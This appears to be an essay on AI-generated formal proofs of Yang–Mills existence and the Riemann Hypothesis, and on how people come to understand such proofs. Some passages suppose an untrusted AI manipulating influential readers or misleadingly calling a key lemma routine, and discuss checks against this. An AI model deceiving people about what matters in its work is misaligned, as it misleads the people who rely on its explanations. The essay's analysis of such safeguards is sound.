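In October 2026, OpenAI restricted who could read an AI's proof, for reasons unrelated to influence. The proof concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. To solve one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's prize problems, mathematicians must show that the theory can be defined rigorously and that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed that the AI had proved the first part.

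*Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), a post on a blog highly critical of the episode, quotes OpenAI's timetable. The model produced a proof in ordinary language on 9 September. OpenAI then waited for a Lean version, which was ready on 16 October. It announced the result ten days later but, instead of publishing the 1,147 pages, gave them to five physicists led by David Gross, who said they wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. A group of mathematicians who advise OpenAI on how to release results called for immediate publication.

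On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and released about a million lines of Lean. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that it still held back the prose, which the members said they did "not claim to fully understand". By late November the committee had relented and published the prose too. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, from the same blog, links to a statement in which the committee acknowledges "a good deal of controversy". The committee explained that it had neither expected nor asked for such an important claim, and had felt a duty to check the claim carefully before passing it on.

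This argument has some merit. A kernel checks only the Lean code, and the Navier–Stokes paper had shown that the prose can give a different argument from the code. But OpenAI had already made its announcement, so the committee wasn't preventing a doubtful claim from spreading. A commenter on the blog compares this to a preprint server that posts extraordinary titles and abstracts but withholds the papers. Publishing the prose also wouldn't have interfered with the committee's assessment, which, according to the post, consisted mainly of checking that the Lean code matched the claims.

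For two weeks, the secrecy kept outsiders from knowing exactly what OpenAI had proved. A more limited release could have avoided this. The day after the Lean code came out, *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argued that the theorem establishes only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. The committee disagrees, at least to the extent that it thinks the model met the first requirement, and one of its members, Arthur Jaffe, co-wrote that description. Outsiders can have this argument without understanding the proof, but they need the formal statement and its definitions, so people should publish those even if they release nothing else but the verdict.

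A committee worried about influence would have started with the Lean code and used a machine to check whether the theorem was proved. It would have shown the prose to as few people as possible, and preferably not to the five eminent physicists whose judgement everyone was waiting for, because an AI with aims of its own would gain much more from impressing them than from impressing a graduate student. The safer readers are people who know the subject but have no say over how much the world trusts or uses the AI. They could write their own account for the eminent physicists to read.

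Such a committee would also find it hard to release the code and keep back the explanation. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the Lean release, other groups were using AI agents to derive documents like the one the committee was withholding, and were making them public. The same thing happened with the Riemann proof, for which Root.cz lists two reconstructions, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, both written with a lot of help from AI. Once a formal proof is public, people will get explanations of it from whichever models they like, including the AI that wrote the proof if they have access to it. Anyone who wants to control the explanation therefore has to hold back the formal proof as well. Even releasing only a list of lemmas might not prevent this for long, since a capable AI could try to fill in the missing proofs.

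## Turning a checked proof into human understanding

Explanations of a public proof can appear within hours, but people take much longer to understand the proof. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* describes a talk in which Terence Tao divided work on a proof into generation, verification and digestion. AI has greatly sped up the first two. In digestion, which Tao called "subjective and human-paced", people turn a correct proof into understanding they can use and teach.

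Mathematicians were reworking proofs to understand them better long before AI. Richard Dedekind published four versions of his proof of one theorem about factorisation, as Avigad notes, and others spent ninety years reworking the proof of Dirichlet's 1837 theorem about primes. But a proof may now arrive without an author who understands it, so readers have to start from the proof file.

### A small proof, digested

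Suppose an AI produces 200 lemmas in Lean that prove a theorem about primes: for every positive integer n, the product of all primes greater than n and at most 2n is less than 4ⁿ. For n = 10, the primes are 11, 13, 17 and 19. Their product is 46,189, which is less than 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

The first job is to map which results depend on which. Lean keeps track of this, so an ordinary program can draw the map. Imagine that nearly everything leads to two lemmas about a sequence the AI has called c, which starts with c(0) = 1 and continues by the rule

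c(n + 1) = c(n) × 2(2n + 1) / (n + 1)

One lemma is that every prime between n and 2n divides c(n), and the other is that c(n) is less than 4ⁿ. Someone can check whether these two lemmas make up most of the proof by assuming both and seeing how much is left to prove. Here little remains except the fact that a number divisible by several different primes is also divisible by their product, and so is at least as large as that product.

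The next step is to restate the two lemmas in terms people already know. The sequence begins 1, 2, 6, 20, 70, 252, and a mathematician would probably recognise it as the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. In Mathlib it is named `centralBinom`. With this description, both lemmas are easy to prove. There are 4ⁿ ways to choose any number of things from 2n, and c(n) counts only some of them. Also, c(n) equals (2n)! / (n! × n!), and a prime between n and 2n divides the numerator but not the denominator, so it divides c(n).

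Working through a case by hand helps at this point. For n = 10, the central binomial coefficient is 184,756 = 2² × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19, which includes all four primes between 10 and 20. Somebody can then shorten the proof by using Mathlib's existing results about `centralBinom`, and the kernel will confirm that the shorter version proves the same theorem.

The remaining argument is short enough to teach. A number divisible by many different primes must be large, so finding a fairly small number divisible by all the primes in question limits how many of them there can be. The idea goes back to Pafnuty Chebyshev in the nineteenth century. A person could have read all 200 correct lemmas and missed it.

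The steps of a bigger proof wouldn't come in such a tidy order. When a hand calculation makes no sense, somebody has usually misread the map or picked the wrong lemma. The teaching also goes beyond one lecture. Alex Kontorovich uses the word "canonization" for making a piece of mathematics general, reusable and compatible with the rest of the field. Panidapu reports that Maryna Viazovska, a Fields medallist, wants proofs with parts that other people can reuse.

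### When nobody trusts the helper

An AI could do all of this for the small theorem in seconds, and people will want its help with a large proof. If they don't trust it, they can still give it the jobs whose results a kernel can check. For example, if the AI claims that c(n) is the number of ways to choose n things from 2n, it can prove this in Lean, and people need to read only the one-line statement. The kernel can check a shorter proof in the same way. Making the map doesn't require an AI.

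The kernel can't check whether the helper has picked out the steps worth learning. An AI that wanted to keep people away from an idea could leave it in the proof but describe it as routine. Even an honest helper may obscure the important step, since Tao complains that language models tend to give a deep inequality no more space than an obvious simplification.

Assuming a lemma instead of proving it is a partial defence here too. If the helper calls a lemma routine, but assuming it makes 90% of the file unnecessary, somebody should look at that lemma closely. The lemma may be tedious rather than deep, but the helper's description was at least incomplete.

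People should do the hand calculation and the teaching themselves. A reader who picks n = 10 and works through it by hand gets an example that the AI didn't choose for her. If she then writes her lecture without the helper, starting from only the lemma statements where those are enough, she will find out which parts she can't explain. This is slow, and the AI has still chosen which proof she studies.

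### Badly explained, or too complex

The procedure worked on the 200 lemmas because they explained a short idea badly. Some proofs may not contain a short idea. In interviews that HeadTopics summarises, Daniel Litt said people might fail to understand a proof because it is poorly explained, or because it is so complex that nobody could read it in a lifetime. He expects many mathematicians to work on a proof of the first kind, with help from AI. A map of a proof of the second kind would have too many essential parts for anyone to hold in mind, and restating them wouldn't reduce the number.

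A file's length is a poor guide to which kind of proof it contains. Someone reading one line a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need about 157 years to read Alpöge's original archive and about eight months to read the compact version, though each line of the compact version may well be harder. Five days of rewriting therefore moved the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis across Litt's line.

A proof may stay long for a good reason, or because people stopped looking for a shorter one too early. There is no practical way to show that a long proof is the shortest possible, so nobody can be sure that it belongs to Litt's second kind. People can only try to digest it, after deciding how many years they are willing to spend.

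### The Liquid Tensor Experiment

In 2020 Peter Scholze asked people who formalise mathematics for help with one of his proofs. The theorem was part of his work with Dustin Clausen to rebuild parts of analysis with algebraic tools. He had spent much of 2019 on the proof, "almost getting crazy over it", and still had small doubts. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to check the argument.

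Johan Commelin led a team that put the proof into Lean, a project called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. After half a year they had confirmed the part that worried Scholze, and they finished the whole theorem in 2022. The proof needed only minor corrections. According to slides on the Lean website, the team verified and simplified it without fully understanding it.

A contributor can simplify a Lean proof even if she couldn't explain the theorem, because she needs only the statement of a lemma to work on it. When she finds that a lemma needs weaker assumptions than the original argument made, the whole proof becomes simpler.

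Halfway through the formalisation, Scholze wrote that he had realised that his own argument worked by turning an awkward geometric problem about real numbers into a better-behaved one about integers. He noticed this because the team had to formalise a lot of geometry that he had passed over quickly. He later described Lean as "an assistant in navigating through the thick jungle that this proof is".

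So people can check a proof before they understand it, and checking it can help them understand it. This is encouraging for AI proofs, but the team had an advantage that readers of Alpöge's archive lack. Scholze had written his proof for people and was there to answer questions. The team went from an explanation to code, and filling in an existing explanation is probably easier than recovering one from code that never had it.

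### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem shows that people can study a proof for decades and still understand only part of it. The plan of the proof is easy to follow. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest regions. If it had a region with three neighbours or fewer, you could merge that region into one of them and colour the smaller map with four colours. When you put the region back, at least one of the four colours would be free for it. So the smallest map that needs five colours has no such region.

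Appel and Haken did the same for more complicated patches of regions. They listed patches, at least one of which must appear in every map. They used a computer to show that none of these patches could occur in the smallest bad map, so there is no bad map.

The original list had well over a thousand patches. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas cut it to 633, still using a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant now called Rocq, which settled any remaining doubts about correctness. People have mapped the proof, shortened it and taught its plan to students, but they still have no conceptual explanation of why all 633 patches work, only a computer's check of each one.

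The theorem doesn't fit neatly on either side of Litt's line. The plan isn't badly explained, and a list of 633 patches isn't obviously too long to work through in a lifetime. But someone who went through the computer's work on every patch would probably learn little that she could use elsewhere. Restating the important part in known terms is the step that failed, because that part is a list and nobody has found an idea to replace it, though someone still might.

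### The Riemann proof in December 2026

Readers of the Riemann proof have made much quicker progress, at least in understanding its overall structure. The rh-trim project failed to make the archive much shorter, but it did show how the code was organised. ITHome reports that the final argument uses only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including established theories that nobody had put into Lean before.

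*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide on the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki's website, divides the argument into fourteen components. It describes the overall argument as one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps.

The well-understood steps are surprisingly easy to explain. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to the error in a formula for counting primes. A zero with real part 1/2 gives a wave whose height grows like √x. A zero with real part 0.6 would give a wave that grows like x^0.6, which at x = 10²⁰ would be about 100 times higher, ignoring constants. Each wave rises as well as falls, so showing that a certain weighted sum over primes never rises much above √x is enough to exclude such a zero. Waves from different zeros might cancel at one particular x, so the proof limits the sum at every x from some Y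 up to Y^(3/2), for values of Y as large as you like. This excludes zeros to the right of the line where the real part is 1/2. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs on either side of it, so there are none to the left either.

The guide's contributors used Lean to check this part separately, with the hard estimate as an explicit assumption. Anyone can therefore be confident that the estimate is enough, whether a person or an AI wrote the guide.

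People are stuck on the estimate. According to Root.cz, a fifteen-step account by Michael Rubinstein depends on objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. Chebyshev's argument has the same conflict in a much simpler form, so working through it first seems a good way to prepare. But for large n, his limit on the sum of the logarithms of the primes is about 39% too high, while the Riemann Hypothesis requires an error not much bigger than the square root of n. To get that close, Alpöge and Claude needed long chains of theta lifts and a lot of modern number theory.

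Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, gives a longer account of the case of the zeta function itself. The first draft, on 21 November, had 164 pages, and the next day's had 265. He derives the Riemann Hypothesis from the hard estimate and two others, and proves the other two from published theorems for suitably chosen primes. He reduces the hard estimate to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, none of which he proves outright. He also works through the simplest case in full. It comes from the lemniscate, a figure-eight curve, and serves the same purpose as n = 10 did for the 200 lemmas.

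A much shorter account, Holtz's *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (2026), followed on 2 December. It builds on Rubinstein's draft and Sernau's simplification, and works with a sum over inert primes, which are primes that stay prime in a larger number system. For example, among the numbers a + bi with a and b integers, 7 is inert, but 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Holtz states in the abstract that she doesn't derive the arithmetic bound.

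By early December, people could read a fairly complete explanation of why the estimate implies the Riemann Hypothesis, but only a partial explanation of why the estimate is true. The Lean code proves both the implication and the estimate. The two AI-assisted reconstructions of more than a thousand pages give more detail, but Root.cz reports that nobody has independently reviewed them in full. When Sernau released his versions, no mathematician had read either from start to finish.

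Nearly all this explanatory work has relied on AI, and much of it on Claude. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn 2026), an interactive website for people outside mathematics, starts with a sum you could do by hand. Casey Dunn commissioned it, and Fable 5.2, another Claude model, wrote it. A reader could learn about the zeta function, the proof and its importance entirely from the family of systems that found the proof. Rubinstein and Holtz agree with Naskręcki's guide about where the difficulty lies, but their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because Holtz started from Rubinstein's account and had Claude's help.

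Alpöge hasn't finished either. He says he intends to do his best to understand the argument and its simplifications, speak about it, and write it up properly.

The proof looks more like Litt's first kind than his second, because it shrank quickly and number theorists already know its main ingredients. But people have only understood the part that was always going to be easier. The thirteen hypotheses could each have a short explanation, or some could end up like the 633 patches.

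### Testing whether anyone understands

If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad argues, people can test for it. The person taking the test should come from outside the project and work without an AI. Otherwise the result may measure only the AI's abilities.

Tao's nightmare, as Panidapu recounts it, is a verified solution that no human expert can give a talk on or answer questions about. So the obvious test of whether a reader understands a proof is to have her give a talk explaining why the theorem holds. For Chebyshev's theorem, she should get quickly to the number that is small but divisible by all the relevant primes. For the Riemann Hypothesis, someone today could probably explain the half about waves but would have trouble with the half about theta lifts.

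Someone with a good memory can give a talk on a proof without understanding it, so their answers to questions are a better test of understanding. Even then, an audience that doesn't know the proof may accept a fluent explanation that gives the wrong reason.

A reader who understands a proof should be able to predict where its method fails. Chebyshev's argument gives an upper bound on the number of primes between n and 2n. Someone who understands it should see that it doesn't prove there are any, because c(n), the binomial coefficient (2n choose n), could in principle be large without them.

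A well-known test case for proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis is a function that Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found in 1936. It has much the same mirror symmetry as zeta but has infinitely many zeros off the line. A proof that relied only on the symmetry would also apply to their function, where its conclusion is false. Unlike their function, zeta is also a product with one factor for each prime. A reader who understands Alpöge's proof should predict that it fails for their function at the step that turns information about primes into information about zeros.

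An expert might get this right from what she knows about zeta functions in general, without learning anything from the proof. A worse problem with a really new method is that nobody may know the right answer. She could drop an assumption in Lean and see which step fails, but the theorem might still be true for another reason.

**Can she adapt it?** Chebyshev's argument also works with (3n)! / (n!)³, which is less than 27ⁿ and divisible by every prime between n and 3n. When n = 4, this is 34,650, which is divisible by 5, 7 and 11. Someone who knew only the rule for c(n) would be unlikely to think of this version.

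In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Soon afterwards the mathematician Will Sawin published a refinement that gives an explicit lower bound. He could hardly have done that knowing only that the conjecture was false.

Axiom's extension of the Riemann proof to other zeta functions is harder to interpret as evidence of human understanding. It came nine days after Alpöge's release, but an AI company can adapt a proof by running its AI, and outsiders can't tell from the code how much anyone there understood. Failure to extend a proof isn't conclusive evidence that people don't understand it either, because some methods work for only one problem.

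One way to test whether a reader understands a proof is to change a step in the exposition and see whether she finds the error. For example, the altered copy might claim that *every* prime up to 2n divides the central binomial coefficient c(n). A reader who tries n = 5 will find that c(5) is 252, which isn't divisible by 5. The error has to be in the prose, since the proof checker's kernel would catch it in the code. Some readers should get copies with no errors, because otherwise someone who objects to every step would pass the test.

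This is the easiest of the four to mark, and it is especially useful for readers of AI expositions because it shows whether they check what they read. But Henri Poincaré observed that people can confirm every step of a proof and still not know why the steps come in that order. A careful reader could find every mistake planted among the 200 lemmas without noticing that c(n) counts the ways to choose n things from 2n.
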